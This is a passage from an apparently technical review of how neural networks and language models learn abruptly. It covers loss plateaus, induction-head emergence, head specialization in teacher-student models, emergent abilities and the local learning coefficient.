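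Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the first step in isolation, using a single head that has to return the previous token at every position. They calculated the most probable attention pattern for a given number of training sequences. With 25 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of five, the head attends to all positions equally until there are about 300 training sequences. The best solution then jumps to copying the previous token, and the loss drops abruptly.

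The jump comes from the softmax function. Moving attention slightly away from the uniform pattern requires a relatively large change in the weights and improves the predictions very little. Once the head clearly favors the previous token, the same improvement requires a smaller change. Uniform attention can therefore remain a local optimum after copying has become the better solution, which makes the transition first-order. With linear attention, the head instead starts averaging over the context through a continuous transition, then shifts gradually toward copying.

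Networks trained with the optimizer Adam closely followed these predictions. The model has only one head, so differentiation between heads cannot cause this sharp change, as it does in Catteau and colleagues' model. The change also occurs as the amount of data varies, and the theory does not predict how long a plateau would last during training.

For complete language models, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the training step at which induction heads emerge. They varied the batch size B (sequences per step) and the context size C (here, tokens per sequence) and found

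steps = 574,000/(B^0.37 C^0.62).

The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to it did not significantly improve the prediction. This is hard to reconcile with a simple committee machine, whose plateau gets longer as the teacher and student widen. But larger language models also have more layers and heads, so several effects could cancel out.

The effect of batch size provides a rough test of the cause. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 sequences reduces the predicted time from about 2,800 to 780 steps but increases the data used from about 46 million to 407 million tokens. If the time depended only on the amount of data, the number of tokens would stay the same. The number of steps would stay the same if the models were escaping a saddle at a fixed learning rate with little gradient noise. The prediction falls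 between these two cases.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the second token followed it again. When 10 percent of tokens were such repeats, the fitted minimum reliability for induction heads to form was about 37 percent. When only 1 percent were, the minimum rose to 89 percent. In a separate experiment with natural text, more repetition made the heads develop faster and become stronger once they had begun to form, but did not significantly change when they began.

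Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, so copying could not be foreseen from a model's behavior. The formula for induction heads may avoid this problem because it predicts the onset from the training settings.

### Plateaus with a single head

Training a transformer with only one head directly tests whether plateaus require head specialization. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with a one-layer linear-attention model. The model receives a list of 16 numbers and has to copy the first number, then give the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. Every training step uses new examples, so the model cannot rely on memorizing them.

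The loss still stalled and then dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the model had a partial solution that copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums. It also tended to output the same number repeatedly. Its hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its answers, became almost parallel across output positions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The repetition and the similarity were absent at the start, appeared within about 50 steps, and faded as the model improved.

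This representation collapse resembles the symmetric plateau, but the similarity is between hidden states at different positions rather than between the weights of different units. A single head can cause it by attending to a similar mixture of tokens at every position, so researchers looking for specialization need to compare the heads themselves, not just the hidden states.

The slow part of training was learning where to attend. The share of attention on the correct tokens rose gradually while the loss was still almost flat. Gopalani and Hu then intervened in several ways:

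- Multiplying the attention on the correct tokens by ten shortened the plateau and reduced the collapse. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both.
- Starting with the final attention weights and token representations, and training the rest from scratch, removed the plateau almost entirely.
- Starting with the final weights of the other hidden layer, and training the attention from scratch, left the plateau in place.

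The model still has interchangeable units in its other hidden layer, but the last two results mean that their differentiation cannot explain the plateau either. These units learned quickly once the attention was right, and having them ready in advance did not help. Small starting weights remain a possible cause, since linear attention multiplies several sets of weights, and Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is so slow to learn. Models with softmax attention, several heads or more layers behaved similarly, and softmax made the plateau longer.

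Representation collapse also occurs in large language models, so it is not limited to small artificial tasks. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine between hidden states at different positions rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. But Gopalani and Hu intervened on attention only in small models, so they did not test whether attention also limits early learning in Pythia or OLMo-2.

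Single-head plateaus do not rule out specialization in models with more heads, and the single-location task can produce both kinds of plateau. For one head, m̄² and M are equal, and the expansion of the error shows that zero weights are unstable only if the feature variance ν exceeds L/(L − 3), for L > 3. With five tokens, a single head that starts near zero never learns a feature with a variance below 2.5, while two heads can learn it by separating. Above 2.5, a single head can also escape, after a plateau that again grows with log D.

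Training the same model with one head and with several would help identify the cause of a plateau. If the drop disappears with one head, it requires several heads, and differentiation between them is a plausible explanation. If a similar drop remains, as in Gopalani and Hu's task, the plateau has another cause, at least in the single-head model.

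## New skills in large language models

A skill can appear suddenly in language models in two senses. Within one training run, performance may stay near zero for thousands of steps and then rise quickly. Or, in a family of trained models, only those above a certain size may have the skill. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the second sense and calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't.

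Specialization theory follows one network through training, so it directly addresses skills that appear abruptly during training. To explain skills that appear abruptly as model size increases, it needs an added assumption. One candidate is that models of all sizes go through the same transition, but only the larger ones reach it before training ends, because they learn faster or train for longer. Another is that small models have too few units to learn the skill at all.

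Both may be true of inferring what labels mean from a few examples in the prompt, a skill that *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tracks in publicly released models.

| Parameters | Training step at which the skill appears |
|---|---|
| 70 million | Not by step 143,000 |
| 160 million | About 12,400 |
| 410 million | 3,933 |
| 1 billion | 3,822 |

At step 10,000, the skill would seem to emerge between 160 and 410 million parameters, but at the end of training, between 70 and 160 million.

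Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size, on continuing a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. When only one model of each size is trained, a gradual rise in the share of models that learn a skill can look like a threshold.

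### Scores that count only complete answers

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. If each token of a five-token answer is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. Each model in the table is larger than the previous one and has half the previous model's loss per token, −log p.

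| Loss per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 61% |

The loss improves at a steady rate, but the score for complete answers stays near zero for the first two models. Longer answers delay the rise further. With 20 tokens, the third model would score only 0.03 percent. In a real example, Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more digits right in addition problems, so improvement looked gradual when the researchers gave credit for partly correct sums.

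The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the abilities "evaporate" under other scores, and calls Schaeffer and colleagues' cutoff for emergence strict. A better reply is to find abrupt changes in a continuous measure, as Baherwani and colleagues did. They measured the probability of the correct token on tasks with one-token answers. The probability stayed very small and then jumped between two checkpoints.

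This only partly answers the objection. After the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump may be less sudden than it looks. Plotting probabilities can also hide early progress, because an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat on a graph even though it halves the loss.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a stronger claim with weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Several statistics of the words it generated changed together around epochs 230 to 250, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. But they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text, so a three-letter word needs three right letters in a row, which creates the same kind of threshold as in the five-token example.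 The loss showed no abrupt change, and they did not examine the model's internals. They also tested only one model size, so they could not check whether the change sharpens with size, as a phase transition should.

### How many abrupt changes produce a smooth loss curve

The overall loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, even if some skills appear abruptly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how both can happen in a teacher-student model. The teacher has many perpendicular directions, and the strength of the p-th is proportional to p^(−β), with β above ½. The activation is even and has no second-order term in its Hermite expansion, as with He₄, so finding each direction requires a long search.

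The overlap m between a student unit and the direction it will learn grows as it would if that were the only direction to learn. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, He₄, and a direction of strength a, m rises sharply near t = 1/(8a m²(0)), where m(0) is the starting overlap and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If all the overlaps start equal, the student learns the p-th direction at a time proportional to p^β.

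Learning a direction removes an amount proportional to a² from the loss. After the student has learned the first p directions, the remaining loss is therefore proportional to

Σ q^(−2β) over q > p ≈ p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1).

By time t, the student has learned a number of directions proportional to t^(1/β), so the loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β). When β = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss. In that case, learning the tenth direction removes about 10 percent of the remaining loss and learning the hundredth removes about 1 percent, so the individual drops soon become too small to see.

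This derivation treats each direction separately. Ren and colleagues proved that this is nearly correct for one-pass SGD if the weights start very small and the number of directions is at most a small power of the input dimension. Small units hardly affect one another, and a direction that the student has learned no longer contributes to the error. The student's units still specialize, but each finds its direction independently rather than by leaving a symmetric plateau.

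The model also produces emergence as the student gets wider. A student with m units can learn roughly m directions, up to a logarithmic factor, so a wider student learns some directions that a narrower one never learns.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed that language models learn separate skills, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that frequency, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−α/(α+1)). They tested the idea with 500 tasks of unequal frequency, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. The loss on each task stalled and then dropped, while the total loss fell smoothly.

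Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills are independent and that a network has either learned a skill or not. Ren and colleagues say that a 2024 model by Nam and colleagues also separates the skills from the start. In their own model, a unit can be drawn to several directions at once, so they had to prove that the directions separate.

The two models can also predict different rates of improvement. If each skill contributes equally to the loss in both (2β = α + 1), Ren and colleagues' exponent is 2α/(α + 1), twice Michaud and colleagues' value. This is because a weak direction that contributes a² to the loss takes time proportional to 1/a to learn, while a rare skill that contributes the same amount takes time proportional to 1/a². The exponents agree if Ren and colleagues' model uses a lower learning rate, so that noise does not overwhelm the weaker directions. Nguyen and Barbier found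 the same exponent for the best achievable error as data increases, so it is impossible to tell from the exponent alone whether the hidden steps are dynamical escapes or statistical transitions.

Inputs with a power-law spectrum can also produce a smooth curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence of hidden steps. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The tokens that improved at several sizes may depend on several skills, or the skills themselves may develop gradually. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) favors the second explanation, in which models learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

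### The plateau before factual recall

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained transformers on invented biographies and found a plateau in the loss itself. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The test biographies described the same people in new wording, so the models could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

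The models first learned how common each attribute was. Their loss then stalled at the lowest level they could reach without knowing anything about specific people. It fell again later, as they learned facts about those people.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues see this as support for a statistical explanation, in which a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. They also consider that the model may be near a saddle.

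Another experiment suggests that lack of data does not fully explain the plateau. A new model trained from scratch, but given the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, had no plateau, although it still had to learn the facts. In ordinary training, attention to the person's name rose while the loss was flat. Until this attention develops, the error signal spreads over irrelevant words and the model learns facts slowly.

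This plateau also appeared when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent mechanism, which processes the words in order, so it does not require differences among attention heads. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau. Model size mattered less than the data, so the researchers suggest that some skills may appear only in larger models because those models train for longer.

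### Attention patterns and skills in pretraining

Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar test on the Pythia models. They took the last checkpoint before a skill appeared and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement. For the repetition task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy. Before the skill appeared, these heads had spread their attention almost evenly across tokens.

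*The Kinetics of Training* reports that the internal mechanism appeared before the corresponding behavior in all 15 combinations of model and task. The few-shot skill in the table above took about five times as much training to appear as the induction mechanism it uses.

These results make attention a likely bottleneck but do not show that heads had to differentiate. Uniform attention before a jump is consistent with a symmetric plateau, but also with heads that start with small weights and search independently. Baherwani and colleagues lean toward independent search because transformers with more heads learned their artificial tasks better, which they attribute to a greater chance that at least one head finds the right pattern.

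### Rewards for complete solutions

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model only if its final answer is right. This all-or-nothing threshold is part of the training signal, so it can make learning itself abrupt. If each of L steps is right with probability p, the average reward is p^L, ignoring lucky guesses, and its slope with respect to p is Lp^(L−1). At p = 0.5, the slope is 0.31 for five steps but only 0.00004 for 20. At p = 0.9, the slope for 20 steps is 2.7. Practice on short problems can therefore make long ones learnable by raising p.

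In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified transformer that can already carry out single steps and has to learn which step comes next. They proved that when the training problems differ greatly in length, the model masters one length, stalls for a long time and then quickly masters the next. When the gaps between lengths are smaller, the stalls are much shorter. They saw similar behavior when they trained a model to multiply numbers of varying digit lengths.

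This transformer has only one attention pattern to learn and no heads that could specialize. Its training plateaus because it lacks a useful reward signal, and supervised training with feedback on every step avoids the first plateau.

### Combined skills, prompting and post-training

Specialization theory does not explain how a language model combines skills. In Ren and colleagues' model, learning one direction does not help the student learn another. With staircase functions, learning some variables does help with learning others, but only when the variables are part of a known formula.

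Real skills do not follow such a strict order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that different models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But of the 76 combined tasks, 19 emerged before one of their two component tasks and three before both. A model may solve a combined task in a way the task's designers did not expect, or the test for a component may be harder than intended. Learning curves from simple tasks alone also predicted those of combined tasks less accurately than curves from a mix of simple and other combined tasks did. This suggests that combining skills involves something the components alone do not capture.

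New skills can differ in how abruptly they appear. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that transformers learned to copy facts from the prompt during a sharp drop in the loss, but learned later skills more gradually.

A better prompt can reveal a skill without changing any weights, whereas specialization is a change in the weights. If a model's score jumps on a test with one fixed prompt, the model may have learned the skill, or it may only have begun to respond to that prompt.

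Post-training, which adapts a model after pretraining, changes the weights of a network that already has many skills. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly refines existing ones. Training on new material can also damage old skills. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on facts about new people, the models quickly forgot facts about the earlier ones, although attention patterns stayed stable. The classic teacher-student model does not cover these cases, because its student starts untrained and its teacher never changes.

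## Measuring specialization inside trained networks

In the theory, overlaps between student and teacher units reveal specialization. A network trained on photographs or text has no teacher, so researchers need other measures. They can compare the network's units with each other, with known features of the data, or with the units of another network. They can also measure the shape of the loss around the network's weights.

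### Similarity between units or heads

The simplest substitute is the cosine between two units' weight vectors, tracked over training. In the narrow committee machine, it rises to nearly one on the plateau and falls to zero as the units specialize. Sagitova and colleagues measure the cosine between the two heads of their attention model. This cosine is higher when the constant feature is stronger and lower when the feature whose sign changes is stronger.

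In an ordinary transformer, it is less obvious which weights to compare. A head's attention scores depend on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product KᵀQ. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, point out that replacing Q with M⁻¹Q and K with MᵀK leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Two heads with identical attention can therefore have very different key matrices. Comparing the products or the attention patterns avoids this problem.

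Heads can also become more similar while they acquire their functions. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a linear formula predicts one head's keys from another's. The prediction explained less than 5 percent of the variation on average in an untrained Llama-3.1 8B, and about half for a typical pair in the trained model. In OLMo-2 checkpoints, the key matrices within a layer increasingly shared directions during training, the query matrices did so more slowly, and the value matrices hardly did at all. By this measure, heads start out different and become more alike, whereas specialization from a symmetric state would make them less alike. But heads with predictable keys can still attend to different tokens, because their queries may differ.

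### Alignment with known features

Two heads can also become less similar without specializing. Suppose they share a direction s, and the network could improve by learning a feature F. Let n be a random direction, where s, F and n are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. If the heads separate along n, their weight vectors are s + an and s − an, and the cosine between them is (1 − a²)/(1 + a²). The cosine is the same if they separate along F instead.

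| Separation a | Cosine between the heads | Overlaps with F, separating along n | Overlaps with F, separating along F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

The overlaps with F show that the heads specialized in only one of the two cases. A researcher who looked only at the cosine would conclude that they had specialized in both. In their attention model, Catteau and colleagues found heads that differ without specializing, so they track the distance between heads separately from the heads' overlaps with the features.

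Researchers studying real networks have used grammatical relations and the frequencies of modular addition as the features. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) instead derives features from the leading terms of the training gradient and compares them with individual attention heads of Pythia-1.4B. The heads' similarities to these features diverge faster in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24.

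An alignment measure can only find features that the researcher thought to look for, and it can miss heads that each learn a mixture of features. The attachment score for BERT-Small is the best of 64 results, from 32 heads each tested in two directions, so some of the score is due to selection. Scoring each grammatical relation separately would show whether different heads are best at different relations, which is closer to what specialization means.

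Heads can also change roles. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed heads that help a language model retrieve specific answers. Of the heads that had this role in either the final model or the preceding checkpoint, only 20 percent had it in both. If the two sets were equally large, only a third of the heads kept their role between the checkpoints. A measurement at a single checkpoint can therefore be misleading.

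### Another network as the reference

When the features are unknown, a second network trained from different starting weights can take the teacher's place. Its units come in a different order, so researchers first pair the two networks' units. Convergent-learning studies pair units whose activations correlate on the same inputs, while weight-matching studies pair units with similar weights. For a single hidden layer, weight matching amounts to the permutation-matched overlap that Zhou and colleagues use for a student and its teacher.

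A useful measure of specialization is the average cosine of the matched pairs of units minus that of all other pairs. The matched pairs alone are not enough, because their cosine is already nearly one on the narrow committee machine's symmetric plateau, where every unit in both networks points in the same direction. After specialization, the matched pairs have a cosine of one, while the cosine of the other pairs has fallen from nearly one to zero. Chance makes the difference positive even for random networks, so it should be compared with the value for two untrained networks.

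The two networks should also be trained on separate samples, since networks that memorize a shared training set can match. In deep networks, reordering one layer's units changes the order of the next layer's inputs, so weight matching has to align all layers together. Matching units by their activations avoids this, but two units may correlate only because both respond to something as simple as an image's brightness.

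Researchers can also restore the teacher-student setting by freezing a trained network and training students on its outputs. They can then compute overlaps directly, with realistic inputs and a realistic target. Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, considered students with the teacher's depth but more units in every layer, and proved that if the gradient is small on every example, each teacher unit in the lowest layer has at least one student unit specialized to it. This holds under mild conditions on the data and the teacher, and the inputs need not be Gaussian. Student units specialize first to teacher units with large outgoing weights. Experiments on artificial data and CIFAR-10 support the theory.

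For two-layer networks, Tian's guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to K^(5/2)N³/ε, where K is the total number of hidden units in both networks, N is the input dimension and ε is the required accuracy. Ignoring constants, 20 hidden units in total and 100 inputs require about 1.8 billion/ε examples, including those generated by a specific kind of data augmentation.

However, this method shows how a student learns from a finished network, not how that network learned from its own data. A student of the same design can also match the frozen network exactly, which may not be possible with the original data. Comparing a run's earlier checkpoints with its final weights is also limited, because the overlap must reach one by the end whatever the network learned, and in lazy training it is close to one throughout.

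### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) roughly counts the independent ways of changing a network's weights that affect the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same function. Measuring it doesn't require known features or a second network.

Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weights whose loss is at most ε higher shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A direction along which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, one along which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and one that does not affect the loss adds nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² therefore has an LLC of 1.5, while w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Multiplying a term by a positive constant does not change its contribution, so 100w₁²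 adds as much as w₁².

The local learning coefficient (LLC) may be linked to specialization. As in Fukumizu and Amari's construction, two identical units can split their total output weight in any proportion without changing the network's output. This is no longer true once the units differ, so specialization will often raise the LLC.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of a language model with about three million parameters throughout training. From each checkpoint, they took many small, noisy training steps, with a penalty that kept the weights close to their checkpoint values, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then divided training into stages at the points where the LLC briefly leveled off.

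| Training steps | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Frequencies of token pairs | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, use of position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No major change found | −0.34 | +1.8 |

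The stage boundaries come from the LLC alone, yet four of the five stages coincide with a recognizable change in the model. The two stages in which the copying and induction heads formed account for only 13 percent of the total fall in loss. The LLC also fell slightly while the previous-token heads formed, so a rising LLC is not a reliable sign of specialization. In a second model, trained on linear regression, the LLC fell sharply while many normalization weights shrank to zero, which has no obvious connection to units taking on different roles.

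The LLC also predicts statistical transitions in Bayesian inference. With n examples, the preferred region of weights is the one with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss and λ is the LLC. A region whose LLC is higher than another's by 10 and whose loss is lower by 0.01 becomes the preferred one at about 9,100 examples. Training with SGD is not Bayesian inference, though, and the general relationship between the two is unknown.

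The most serious limitation of the LLC for studying specialization is that it is defined only at a minimum, while the symmetric plateau lies near a saddle. Near a saddle, the noisy steps can reach a lower loss than the starting point, which distorts the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by keeping the steps close to each checkpoint, but they did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

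*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapted the measure to single heads by varying one head's weights and holding the rest of the model fixed. In the same kind of two-layer transformer, the heads' curves over training started out similar and then diverged. Grouping the curves automatically sorted the heads by function, with induction heads in one group and heads that memorize phrases in another.

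Heads with the same LLC can still do different things. Two induction heads ended with nearly equal LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Removing that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters. At the start of training, random heads can also have similar LLCs even though their weights are unrelated. Diverging LLC curves therefore show that heads develop differently, but not that they leave a symmetric state.

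### A protocol for a real model

Because each measure can mislead, a convincing test would combine several of them with experiments that change the training run:

1. **Track the units through the drop.** Save checkpoints often enough to see whether the heads or units separate before the loss falls. Measure their similarity, their alignment with known features and their match with a network trained on separate data.
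2. **Vary one quantity at a time.** Changing the dimension or the starting weights should shift the drop only logarithmically. Changing the width should shift it as the relevant version of the theory predicts. Adding data to a dataset that is already large enough should hardly matter. Standard initialization shrinks the weights as layers get wider, so the experimenter has to hold their size fixed by hand.
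3. **Compare transition times across seeds.** If differences between heads grow as exp(λt), where λ is now the growth rate, a run whose differences are e times as large early on the plateau should drop 1/λ sooner.
4. **Intervene on the symmetry.** Making the heads identical should prevent the drop. Multiplying their differences by ten should bring it forward by 2.3/λ.

An experimenter can measure the growth rate in the first step, so the numerical predictions in the third and fourth steps have no free parameters. These predictions apply to symmetric plateaus with exponential escape. The predicted times would differ for wide committee machines, where the overlaps grow as a power law. Making heads identical also requires copying their value and output weights and turning off dropout, which would otherwise break the symmetry by randomly removing different parts of each head's attention.

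Yüksel and colleagues carried out much of this protocol on transformers with a single attention layer. Their task, which Catteau and colleagues later reused with fixed datasets, is to predict the next token from three groups of earlier positions, 12 positions in all. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. Over training, the model's predictions resembled those of models limited to the last 4 tokens, then the last 8, then the last 12.

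The interventions used a simplified version of the model. Smaller starting weights slowed learning, as the theory predicts, although this alone does not establish a logarithmic law. When all attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and the model learned only the first group. Symmetry between the heads can explain why it stopped there, but small weights cannot, because the model had already left its starting point. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one and then the other two together. Smaller datasets reduced the number of stages, and with 600 training samples the model relied almost entirely on the first two groups.

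This is strong evidence that heads in a transformer can specialize by leaving a shared state, but the task has three planted patterns in which different heads can specialize. For models trained on natural text, researchers have carried out only parts of the protocol. They have tracked heads in BERT, Pythia and the small model of Hoogland and colleagues, and compared seeds in BERT and Pythia. Catteau and colleagues varied the amount of data for BERT-Small and also tested four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0004, with two seeds each. Syntactic heads emerged at all four rates, so their emergence is unlikely to depend on one particular learning rate.

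The interventions on language models described so far changed which words the heads attend to or transplanted attention patterns from a later checkpoint. Neither kind tests whether the transition depends on breaking the symmetry among heads. An experiment could test this by starting all the heads in each layer as exact copies and keeping them identical throughout training. BERT-Small would be a practical place to start because it is small and its runs are short. If syntactic attention and the drop in loss still appeared on time, differentiation among those heads could not be the cause.
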